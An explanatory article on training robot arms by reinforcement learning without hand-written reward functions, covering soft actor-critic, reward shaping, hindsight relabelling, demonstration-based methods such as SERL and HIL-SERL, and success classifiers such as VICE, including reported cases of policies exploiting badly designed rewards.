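# Robot reinforcement learning without hand-written reward functions

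## What is a reward function, and why is it hard to write one for a robot that sees through a camera?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine receives a number called the reward for what it tries, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that later tries get more reward. A reward function is any rule that gives a robot this number for each state or each attempt. An engineer normally writes it as a small program, with a new one for each task. This is especially hard for robots that work from camera images, so one line of research instead derives the reward from what people supply, such as photographs of the finished task or labels marking attempts as successes or failures.

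### The vocabulary, on one task

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster. At each time step, the robot receives an observation, which here is a single colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, without the angles of its joints or the position of its gripper. It then takes an action, which is a commanded movement of the gripper. The policy is the learned mapping from observations to actions, in this case a neural network, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit, and a rollout is the record of the observations and actions in an episode. The mug started each episode in a different place, and the arm practised for about 6,200 steps, or 90 minutes.

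Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, E is the average over the episodes that policy π produces, and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Singh and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward of 1 at step 51 adds about 0.61 to the return, and the same reward at step 101 adds about 0.37. If the robot is rewarded for reaching the coaster, a policy that gets there sooner earns a higher return.

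A single push matters mostly because of the rewards it makes possible later, so reinforcement learning uses a value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given state. The value is high when the mug is five centimetres from the coaster with the gripper right behind it, and low when the mug is at the far edge of the table. Many algorithms learn a similar function, the Q-function Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward after taking action a in state s. Q(s, a) should equal the reward received for that action plus the discount factor γ times the value of the next state, and training consists largely of reducing the difference between the two.

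On-policy algorithms, such as the popular PPO (proximal policy optimisation), need fresh episodes from the current policy for nearly every update. Off-policy algorithms can reuse stored experience, including that of earlier policies. On a physical arm, where every step takes time and wears the machine, needing fewer new episodes can determine whether an experiment is feasible.

Singh and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018). The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that estimates the Q-function. Every step on the robot goes into a store called the replay buffer, as a record of state, action, reward and next state. The algorithm draws random batches from the buffer, corrects the critic on them, and shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates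 highly. "Soft" refers to an extra term in the objective, which (leaving the discount aside) becomes

J(π) = Σₜ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(·|sₜ)) ]

The entropy H is large when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and small when it nearly always picks the same one. Training therefore pushes the policy to collect reward while acting as randomly as it can, which keeps it exploring. The temperature α sets how much randomness counts relative to reward, and the algorithm tunes it during training. The algorithm also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. With this algorithm, a small four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours of practice. A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve in three hours when Haarnoja and colleagues gave it the valve's position directly, compared with 7.4 hours in an earlier report that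 used PPO.

The critic needs a reward for each stored step, but that number can come from any source, not just a formula. In the mug experiment, Singh and colleagues computed rewards each time they drew a batch from the buffer instead of storing them there, so a revised judgement of what counts as success also applied to old experience.

### Finding the mug

An obvious reward for the mug task is 1 when the mug is within three centimetres of its goal and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues used that threshold to define success in a simulated version of the task, where checking it takes a line of code because the program already has the coordinates of every object. On a real table the robot has only an image of 7,056 pixels, so somebody must build a system that finds the mug and the coaster in the image before the reward can be computed. Learning directly from pixels ("end-to-end" learning) was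 appealing because one network would learn to see and to act together, which would make such a system unnecessary. The central complaint of Singh and colleagues is that the reward requires one anyway. They add that a hand-built detector does not improve over the robot's lifetime, so a robot that depends on one for its reward gets no better at judging its own work, however long it practises.

The other solution is to put a sensor on the object. Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016) did this for door opening in *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*. They attached an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, to the handle on the reverse side of the door and computed the cost (a reward with its sign flipped) from the readings. Chebotar, Kalakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Path Integral Guided Policy Search*, also fixed a sensor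 to the handle. To find out what readings an open door produces, they guided the arm through the motion by hand and recorded the sensor's output. Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded their walking robot for forward speed, which an external motion-capture system measured.

Singh and colleagues also list thermal cameras for tracking liquids, though the work they cite did not use reinforcement learning or a reward. In *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids*, Schenck and Fox (2016) heated the water so that a thermal camera could mark which pixels of a matching colour image showed liquid. They then trained a detector on those labels, and a conventional feedback controller did the pouring. The example still shows what equipment a robot may need just to measure what its user cares about. Schenck and Fox had earlier tried a digital scale under the cup, but its readings often lagged by one to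 two seconds.

The circularity argument overstates the problem with instrumentation, because the reward matters only during training and the sensor can be removed afterwards. In a second version of the valve task, Haarnoja and colleagues attached a small motor to the valve. The motor turned the valve to a new position between episodes and reported its angle for the reward, while the policy received only camera images. After 20 hours of training, the hand could turn the valve to the right position by sight. Sensors do limit generality, because each new task needs its own and a robot cannot practise in a kitchen that has not been fitted with them. In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, a plain-language account of the mug work, Singh (2019) notes that the need for sensors also affected the choice of tasks, since most earlier deep reinforcement learning on real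 robots either used special sensors or kept to tasks that the robot's internal sensors could score.

Internal sensors are a poor basis for a reward when the task concerns something outside the robot. Singh and colleagues also taught their arm to drape a cloth over a box, and for comparison they trained a policy on a hand-written reward, the distance between the gripper and a goal position. The gripper moved straight to the goal and the cloth did not drape, because no straight path can drape it. The comparison is a little unfair because this policy also lacked a camera, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the reward. Still, that reward is highest whenever the gripper reaches the goal position, even if the cloth is badly draped.

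### Sparse and dense rewards

Suppose the perception problem is solved and the mug's position is known. The reward of 1 on the coaster and 0 elsewhere is sparse, meaning it arrives only when the task is done. It is easy to state and fairly hard to get wrong. But at the start of training, the policy moves the gripper more or less at random. If the mug never ends up on the coaster, every episode returns zero, and the algorithm has no basis for ranking one episode above another. In simulation, Singh and colleagues trained a policy with the true sparse reward, running each task five times from different random starts. Only some of the mug-pushing runs succeeded, and nearly all the runs that involved opening a cabinet door by 45 degrees failed.

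A dense reward arrives at every step and rises as the task advances. For the mug, it might be minus the distance from mug to coaster. That distance does not change until the gripper touches the mug, so the designer adds a second term, minus the distance from gripper to mug, and must then choose how to weight the two terms. A gripper that starts on the wrong side of the mug must also travel around it before it can push, and the second term may penalize part of that trip.

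*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (Gu, Holly and colleagues, 2016) trained robots to open a real door, using a reward with one term for the distance from a hook to the door handle and another for the door's angle. Two robots that pooled their experience learned the task in roughly two hours. Their reward plateaued at the level corresponding to a hook near the handle and a door still shut. It rose further only after the robots had caught the handle by accident often enough to learn to reach it consistently.

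### The brick-stacking case

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) documents well how a dense reward goes wrong. The task was to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm existed only in simulation, though it was modelled closely on a real one in the laboratory. The policy received the exact positions of both bricks, and measuring those on a physical table would have taken extra instrumentation.

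When Popov and colleagues gave a robot arm a sparse reward, only for stacked bricks, the policy learned nothing. They then rewarded parts of the task as well, giving the arm 0.125 at each step when its fingertips were near the first brick, 0.25 when that brick was at least three centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked. With rewards for only lifting and stacking, the policy slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reward for reaching sped this up, but the policy did not progress beyond grasping. It learned the whole task only after they added terms that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the held brick neared its target.

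Popov and colleagues met three failures before they reached that version. In the first, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip from which the brick could not be stacked. In the second, the policy held the brick and never placed it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In the third, the policy flipped the brick over and earned the grasping reward without a proper grasp. Popov and colleagues explain that this grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick". They do not say which point it was, but if the program measured the height of a spot on the underside, turning the brick over would raise that spot. The designers had assumed that only a held brick could satisfy the height test. The policy learned the exception during training, as it would learn any behaviour that scores well and is within reach of exploration.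 This is reward exploitation, in which a policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Researchers more often call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

The dense reward may have been avoidable. In the same work, Popov and colleagues also began episodes at random points along the path of an already trained controller, so that some started with the brick almost in place. The sparse reward alone was then enough, and the agent learned to stack within a million steps in every run. This approach requires a controller or a person that can already do the task.

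### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards for intermediate progress is known as shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of it that cannot change which policy is best, and Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives a compact statement. Choose any function Φ over states, called the potential; for the mug it could be minus the distance to the coaster. Then, whenever the robot passes from state s to state s′, add to the ordinary reward

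F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Apart from the discount, the bonus equals the change in potential, so a rise adds reward and an equal fall subtracts the same amount. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel. The first step contributes γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), the second, once discounted, contributes γ²Φ(s₃) − γΦ(s₂), and later steps follow the same pattern. The sum is −Φ(s₁) plus a term for the last state, which vanishes over a long discounted run or when the designer sets the final potential to zero. Since −Φ(s₁) depends only on the starting state, every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

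Other kinds of bonus carry no such guarantee. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that must move along a short chain of positions to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100, and each move earns −1. If every move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1. Each round trip then gains 1, so without discounting, the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each position, a move back earns −4 and the round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus. Klassen also quotes a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around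 the starting point.

The extra rewards in the brick task could change the best policy because they rewarded the arm at every step for being in a particular state. If the sparse stacking reward stayed and the grasping reward became a potential, the arm would gain reward once for lifting the brick, lose it for putting the brick down, and earn nothing more for holding on. Even the misplaced reference point could then no longer change the best policy, because the theorem holds for any Φ.

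It could still slow the search for that policy. Wiewiora proved that, for Q-learning and similar algorithms, shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect as starting the Q-function at Φ. The potential is therefore a first guess at the values, and a poor guess can slow learning greatly. If the initial values are below the true ones, the time to find a goal at all may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which would make learning easy but is unknown at the outset. Evidence from robotics is thin. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based shaping gave only marginal gains in learning speed over ordinary shaping, although its terms were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them.

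None of this helps when the robot sees through a camera, because the potential for the mug is a distance, and a program must still find the mug in the image to compute it.

### What takes the formula's place

Singh and colleagues use "without reward engineering" to mean that nobody programs a reward formula or installs a sensor to supply its inputs. People still have to convey what the task is. They can label attempts as successes or failures, supply pictures of the finished task, demonstrate it, or compare two attempts and pick the better one. They can also use a large pretrained network to score video of the robot. For the mug, people supplied 80 example images of success and answered 25 yes-or-no questions during training. This data trained a success classifier, a network that estimates from an image the probability that the task is done, and its output served as the reward. A policy can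 exploit the classifier's mistakes, much as the simulated arm exploited a badly placed point on a brick.

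## How can a robot learn from a signal that says only success or failure?

A robot rewarded only for success gets no better at a task until it first succeeds. Suppose a task has three steps, such as reaching a plug, gripping it and pushing it into a socket, and random motion completes each step one time in ten. On average, one episode in 1,000 then succeeds (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). At 30 seconds per episode, the robot waits an average of 8 hours and 20 minutes for its first reward. More than a third of robots would wait longer, and a fourth step of the same difficulty would raise the average to 83 hours.

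Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) state in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* that finding a reward becomes exponentially harder as the task gets longer or the action has more dimensions. A one-in-ten chance of success is also too high an estimate for a plug that must enter its socket with less than a millimetre to spare. Yet robots can now learn some insertions of this kind from a binary reward in under an hour, because researchers have found ways to make early successes more likely or to let the robot learn from failures.

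### Seven arms and 580,000 grasps

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained seven robot arms at Google to pick objects out of a bin, using one ordinary camera mounted over each arm's shoulder. An episode earned a reward of 1 if it ended with the gripper holding an object above a certain height, and 0 otherwise. To check, the arm dropped whatever it had picked up, and a program checked whether the camera image had changed. This worked for any object, so nobody had to label attempts, and the arms could practise unattended at night and on weekends.

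QT-Opt learns only a Q-function, without a separate actor network. To choose an action, it draws 64 candidate movements at random, scores them with the Q-function, and keeps the best six. It then draws 64 more from a bell curve fitted to those six, and repeats the selection. Kalashnikov and colleagues collected about 580,000 grasps over four months, or roughly 800 robot hours. A policy trained on this fixed dataset picked up 87% of new objects. After another 28,000 grasps, collected with the policy as it improved, the success rate rose to 96% over 714 attempts, compared with 78% for an earlier method that considered only the next grasp.

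In QT-Opt, a hand-written script, rather than scale, solved the exploration problem. Its rough grasps worked 15 to 30% of the time, which gave the policy successes to learn from. The learned policy took over data collection once it succeeded half the time. The hundreds of thousands of grasps mostly helped it generalise to new objects. QT-Opt was important because it showed that a binary reward and raw images can produce a reliable skill on real machines, but few laboratories could run seven arms for four months to learn one skill. The later systems described below need an hour or two on one or two arms, but they learn much narrower tasks.

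### Learning from the wrong outcome

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found a way to get a reward from failed episodes. They explain it with a toy problem. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and each episode has a random starting string and a random target. The reward is −1 at every step until the string matches the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so random flipping will practically never hit the right one.

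Suppose a policy must turn 0000 into 1011 by flipping one bit at a time. It flips the second bit and then the third, and the episode ends in failure at 0110. The same two flips would have succeeded if the target had been 0110. The algorithm therefore stores the episode twice, once with the real target and once with 0110 as the target, so the second copy ends in success. Changing the target is valid because the target affects which bits the policy flips but not what a flip does. The method requires an off-policy algorithm because the actions in the second copy were chosen for a different target.

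Both the policy and the Q-function take the goal, g, as an extra input, so the Q-function becomes Q(s, a, g). What the network learns about reaching 0110 can then help it reach other strings, including some it has never produced. Standard deep Q-learning solved the problem only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved the problem with 50 bits.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck to a point beyond its reach, and lift a box to a position in the air. They used DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm, which learned none of the three tasks from the binary reward alone but nearly mastered all of them with relabelling. The best version replaced the goal of each stored step with four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same episode. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. It had trained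 on exact box positions, whereas the real robot estimated them from camera images. After retraining in simulation with about a centimetre of random error in the observations, it succeeded in all five. Five trials is a small test, and the policy learned only in simulation.

Relabelling doesn't help with the lifting task if the arm never moves the box, because every relabelled goal is then the box's starting position and the robot learns nothing about lifting. Andrychowicz and colleagues at first had to start half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper, but later found this unnecessary if they mixed goals on the table with goals in the air. Relabelling also needs a program that can determine which goal a given state satisfies. This is trivial for a box with known coordinates, but a robot that has only images must again solve the perception problem.

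### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

A person who can do the task can give the robot examples of success at the start, so it doesn't have to wait for its first reward. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) recorded people guiding an arm by hand through 100 insertions, which took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time per task. They loaded the recordings into the replay buffer before training, in the same format as the robot's own experience, and never deleted them.

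The buffer then holds rewarded steps before the robot has moved. From these, the critic learns that the state just before insertion is valuable, then the state before that, and so on back towards the start of the episode. Vecerik and colleagues sped this up in several ways. Their algorithm replayed a step more often if the critic had predicted it badly, and gave demonstration steps extra priority. It also trained partly on rewards summed over several steps, which carries the final reward backwards faster, and made 40 learning updates for every step the robot took.

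Vecerik and colleagues found that a simulated robot could learn to insert a clip from a binary reward with a single demonstration, even though the demonstration contained only one rewarded step. Across four simulated insertion tasks, their method outperformed plain DDPG, even when DDPG had a carefully tuned dense reward, and the learned policies usually took a quarter to half as many steps as the human had. Direct imitation of the same demonstrations did poorly on every task. They also trained a physical arm to insert a nylon clip, and it again learned faster than with the dense reward, but they did only two physical runs. The arm had no camera, so the researchers gave it the socket's position, and a program computed the reward from its joint angles. The experiment therefore supports using demonstrations to help with exploration, but it does not address perception. Nair and colleagues combined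 demonstrations with hindsight relabelling, and a simulated arm learned tasks such as stacking blocks about ten times faster than with reinforcement learning alone.

Most of the later work builds on RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which Philip Ball and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023). RLPD is soft actor-critic with three changes. The simplest is to draw half of every training batch from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own experience. Suppose 20 demonstrations supply 2,000 steps and the robot has added 38,000. Uniform sampling would take 5% of a batch from the demonstrations, and that share would shrink as the robot gathered more experience, whereas RLPD keeps it at 50%.

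The second change is to make many updates per robot step, so that the robot learns more from each minute of operation. That normally makes the critic unstable, because it starts to assign far too high a value to untried actions. The third change, layer normalisation, limits these estimates by rescaling the signals inside the critic network. On 30 benchmark tasks, RLPD outperformed earlier methods by up to 2.5 times. The exact share of demonstrations in the batch made little difference.

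### SERL

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines RLPD with the other software that a physical robot needs. The paper argues that implementation details limited robot reinforcement learning more than missing algorithms did. The robot was a single arm with wrist cameras and, for one task, a fixed side camera. A person steered it through 20 demonstrations per task with a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls motion in all directions.

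The arm learned to insert a component into a circuit board in 20 minutes and to press a cable into a tight clip in 31 minutes. It also learned to move an object from one bin to another, which took 105 minutes because a second policy had to learn to put the object back. Each policy succeeded in 100 of 100 test trials. Earlier systems took 40 minutes to three hours on similar insertions, though their set-ups differed too much for a strict comparison. Luo and colleagues also trained imitation policies on 100 demonstrations each. The reinforcement learning policies succeeded ten times as often as the imitation policies on the circuit board, five times as often on the cable and 1.7 times as often with the bins.

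In SERL's circuit board task, the gripper held the component rigidly, so a program could judge success from the gripper's position. In the cable and bin tasks, a classifier judged success from camera images and supplied the reward. The circuit board result, the fastest and most precise of the three, is therefore evidence about learning from a sparse reward, but not about learning from one based on camera images.

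Much of SERL's success depends on its controller, the program that turns the policy's commands into forces. The policy chooses a target position ten times a second, and the controller pulls the gripper towards it a thousand times a second, as if by a damped spring. Leaving out smaller corrections, the force is

F = kₚe + k_dė

where e is the gap between the gripper and its target, ė is the rate at which the gap changes, and kₚ and k_d set the stiffness and the damping. A policy that is still exploring will often choose a target on the far side of a solid surface. The gap stays large, the spring pulls hard, and the pins of a circuit board bend. A softer spring would prevent the damage but make the arm imprecise. SERL instead caps e inside the fast control loop, which limits the force on contact and still lets the arm move quickly through free space. Capping the policy's own commands would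 also protect the board, but the arm would then need an enormous number of tiny steps just to reach it.

A group at the University of Washington used SERL to train another arm to insert a peg. Setup took less than three hours and training took 19 minutes, and the policy again succeeded in all 100 trials. The result shows that the software transfers to a second robot, but it is weaker evidence than an independent replication because two SERL authors worked at that university.

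### HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that adds a person who corrects the robot while it trains. Its tasks are considerably harder than SERL's and include using two arms to fit a timing belt around pulleys, assembling a shelf, and knocking one block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The study also appeared in *Science Robotics*, according to Tech Briefs.

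To set up the reward, an operator first steers the robot through successes and failures for about five minutes, collecting roughly 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of anything else. A classifier trained on these images gives a reward when it classifies the task as complete and zero otherwise. It usually exceeds 95% accuracy on test images, and the operator collects more examples if it makes mistakes. (The next section explains how such classifiers learn and how policies exploit them.) The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and training begins.

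During training, the operator watches and can take over with the SpaceMouse at any moment, which is called an intervention. The system stores the policy's own actions only in the buffer of robot experience, but it stores the operator's actions in the demonstration buffer too. Because RLPD draws half of each batch from the demonstration buffer, corrections get the same heavy weight as demonstrations. They also cover situations that demonstrations miss, such as recovering from a half-inserted memory card, which a person who does the task well never records.

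If a task has three steps and the robot succeeds at each one time in ten, its chance of finishing is one in 1,000. When a human operator carries it through one step, that chance rises to one in 100, and the policy gets to practise the other two. Luo and colleagues warn against continually rescuing the robot with long interventions that end in success. These make the critic overestimate values, presumably because early states are credited with successes that the policy could not yet have reached alone. In their own experiments, operators began with long interventions but shortened them as the policy improved, and by the end of training they no longer intervened.

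All the policies succeeded in 100 of 100 test trials. The table gives some of the tasks, with imitation learning for comparison.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Imitation success | Imitation, seconds per attempt | HIL-SERL, seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
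| Fit a car dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

For most tasks the comparison is unusually fair, because the imitation method, HG-DAgger, also learns from corrections, and Luo and colleagues ran it for as many episodes as HIL-SERL, with a similar number of interventions. The methods differ mainly in how they use the human data. HG-DAgger copies the operator's actions, including clumsy ones, while HIL-SERL treats them as experience and uses the reward to learn which are worth repeating. The discount factor also makes faster success worth more, and HIL-SERL's policies took 5.4 seconds per attempt on average, against 9.6 for imitation. Interventions are impractical in the Jenga and pan tasks, so HIL-SERL is compared there with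 plain imitation of 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

A policy that succeeds in all 100 trials could still fail up to about 3% of the time in the long run. The result also applies only to the training conditions. Luo and colleagues varied the starting positions by limited amounts, trained every task from scratch, and did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings. They disturbed some of the policies during an attempt, for example by moving the motherboard or forcing a gripper open, and the arms recovered by following the target or grasping again. They showed these recoveries on video but did not give success rates for them.

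### How much depends on the interventions

Luo and colleagues tested three of the tasks without human demonstrations or interventions, and the success rate was 0% on all three. With 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so, but still no interventions, the robot flipped the object in the pan every time, inserted the memory card in 48% of trials, and never fitted the dashboard panel. With interventions and the usual number of demonstrations, the success rate was 100% on all three tasks.

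How much human help a robot needs depends on the task. The pan and the Jenga tower each require one fast, well-tuned motion, and demonstrations bring the policy close enough to find it by practice. SERL's circuit board and cable tasks also needed no interventions. The dashboard panel is harder because two arms must grip, lift and turn it while aligning several pins. On that task, the robot failed completely without interventions and succeeded completely with them. The success signal identified which outcomes the algorithm should prefer, but the robot would not have reached those outcomes without a person guiding it.

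Human data helps only if the algorithm can depart from it. Luo and colleagues also tried three reinforcement learning methods that keep the policy closer to the human data, giving each method 200 demonstrations. The best of these inserted the memory card in 75% of trials, but none succeeded in more than 18% of trials on the dashboard panel.

### Sparse rewards against dense ones

Sparse rewards are appealing because they specify the result and leave the method open. Policies trained this way have found methods that nobody described. QT-Opt's policy knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grip, and HIL-SERL's dashboard policy learned to lift both arms and start again when the panel jammed. A reward based on distance to the goal would have penalised the dashboard policy while it was lifting the arms.

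Simple dense rewards also failed in several of these studies. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried many variants of a reward for bringing the box closer to its target, but their simulated arm learned none of the tasks. In some runs it learned to leave the box alone, because a clumsy push in the wrong direction lowered its reward. Vecerik and colleagues found that rewarding the plug's distance to the bottom of the socket left the plug pressed against the socket's outside. They eventually got a dense reward to work by scoring the approach to the opening and the insertion separately and carefully balancing the two, but that effort has to be repeated for every new task.

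In practice, QT-Opt and HIL-SERL added penalties to the success-or-failure reward. QT-Opt subtracted 0.05 for every step before the end of an episode, which raised grasp success from 53% to 63% on a fixed set of data. HIL-SERL penalised unnecessary opening and closing of the gripper. Both penalties specify something about how to do the task, although they are much simpler than a formula for progress.

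A sparse reward gives a robot no guidance before its first success, so people have to provide it. They must be able to do the task by remote control and, for harder tasks, watch the robot for an hour or more. Longer tasks also require more human effort. HIL-SERL's attempts last between about 2 and 14 seconds. Luo and colleagues trained three separate policies to assemble the whole shelf and four for the motherboard, and wrote scripted motions to connect the shelf policies. They say it is uncertain whether the method extends to much longer tasks, where each additional step makes a first success less likely.

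### After HIL-SERL

Work published in 2026 mostly keeps the same method and tries to learn more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also starts from 20 demonstrations and SpaceMouse corrections, and shapes the critic's estimates around the actions that the operator chose. It uses HIL-SERL as a baseline on five physical tasks, including long ones with deformable objects. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two other successors, ConRFT and HAPO, which apply human-guided reinforcement learning to large pretrained policies. It argues that all methods in this family still have to learn the entire task through reinforcement learning, including the easy approach through free space, and that nothing in them specifically protects the policy against changes in the camera images.

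*Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) moves further from the binary signal with ARHI, a system that converts occasional human interventions into a dense training signal and uses it to adjust both the reward and the policy. In HIL-SERL, interventions change the policy's experience but not the definition of success. Across six physical tasks, ARHI reduced human effort by 28.0% compared with strong baselines, and its performance dropped 47.6% less when conditions changed after training.

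## Can pictures of the finished task serve as the reward?

Pictures of the finished task can be used to train a success classifier, which then supplies the reward. Classifiers like this rewarded the robot arms in SERL's cable and bin tasks and in HIL-SERL. Singh lists pouring a certain amount of wine, folding clothes and setting a table as tasks a person can specify this way. It is easier to photograph a well-set table than to write a formula for one.

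A policy trained against a fixed classifier often learns to produce images that the classifier wrongly scores as success. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, dealt with this by correcting the classifier while the policy trained. Their robot arm learned three tabletop tasks, each from 80 photographs and a few dozen yes-or-no answers. Later systems such as HIL-SERL went back to a simpler classifier and added much more human help.

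### A classifier trained once

In the simplest version, a person collects images and labels each one y = 1 if the task is done and y = 0 if it is not. A network learns to output p(y = 1 | s), the probability that image s shows success. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the labelled images, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An image of the mug on the coaster adds 0.11 to this loss if the network scores it 0.9, and 2.3 if the network scores it 0.1. Reinforcement learning then starts, with the reward

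r(s) = log p(y = 1 | s)

The logarithm magnifies differences between small probabilities. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the reward, the same as a rise from 0.1 to 1, so the reward can guide the policy even when the robot is far from success. Singh and colleagues observe that these log-probabilities often increase smoothly as the robot nears its goal.

Training determines the network's output only for images that resemble the labelled ones. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 21,168 numbers, and any set of photographs a person can take covers a tiny part of what the camera might see. For all other images, the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Suppose one in 1,000 of the images the arm could produce is a false positive, a failure that the classifier scores as success. A test on random images will show an accuracy of about 99.9%. But the policy gets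 more reward whenever it reaches a false positive, so training makes it return there, and the robot can end up repeating this rare error most of the time. Scoring a success as a failure usually does less harm, because a policy that gets no credit for one successful state can often find another.

Singh gives an example in which an arm had to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm learned a movement that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. Nothing in the training set looked like that movement. A person could photograph it and label it a failure, but that would correct only one error. To prevent all such errors, the person would need examples of failure from every part of the space the robot can reach, including postures nobody would think to photograph.

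### The reward as the probability of an event

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed that the policy's own practice should supply the failures. Their method, VICE, rests on a view of reinforcement learning as a problem of probability. They define an event variable eₜ, which is 1 if a chosen event, such as the mug being on the coaster, happens at step t and 0 if it does not. They then set

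p(eₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

so the reward is the logarithm of the event's probability. (Rewards must then be zero or negative, which a designer can arrange by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them.)

Now suppose that the event happened at every step. Which episodes would best explain that? If p(τ) is the probability of episode τ when the robot acts at random, then Bayes' rule gives

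p(τ | e₁ = … = e_T = 1) ∝ p(τ) · exp(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

An episode whose rewards sum to one more than another's therefore gets an extra factor of e, or about 2.7. The policy whose episodes come closest to this distribution is the one that maximises

E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so this is the objective of soft actor-critic with its temperature set to 1. The algorithm stays the same, but the designer now estimates the probability of an event instead of inventing a scale of rewards, and examples of the event are enough to do that.

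A mug that starts away from the coaster can't be on it at every step, so the condition may look odd. Fu and colleagues also derived a version for an event that must happen at least once:

Q(s, a) = log[ p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) · E exp(V(s′)) ]

The bracket adds the probability that the event happens now to the probability that it doesn't happen now but does later. In a test on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target, with hand-written event probabilities, the block's closest distance to the target was 0.25 with the "at least once" version and 0.36 with the "every step" version, though the average distance was about the same. With probabilities learned from examples, the two versions performed similarly, and the later robot experiments used the "every step" version.

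### Failures from the policy's own practice

To learn the event's probability, VICE trains a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the success examples from whatever the policy has just produced. If a classifier sees equal numbers of items from two sources with probability densities p and q, its best possible output is p/(p + q). Fu and colleagues built that form into the discriminator:

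D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s) )

The program can compute π(a|s) directly, because the policy is its own network, so training only has to learn f. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since D/(1 − D) equals exp(f)/π, this reward works out as

f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

which again has the form of a task reward plus an entropy term. When training converges, f equals the logarithm of the event's probability.

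The π in the denominator keeps f steady as the policy improves. For an action with exp(f) = 0.9, D is 0.9 if the policy picks the action with probability 0.1. If the policy later picks it with probability 0.9, D correctly drops to 0.5, because the action no longer helps to distinguish the two sources. But f has not changed, so the action is worth as much as before. The formula corrects for how often the policy takes an action in a given state, but not for changes in how often the policy visits that state. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this approximation, which causes trouble once the policy starts to succeed.

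Training alternates between the policy and the discriminator. If the policy finds an image that scores high without showing the finished task, that image joins the failures, the discriminator's next updates lower its score, and the policy has to try something else. Nobody has to collect failures separately, because the policy produces the relevant ones as it trains. The scheme resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

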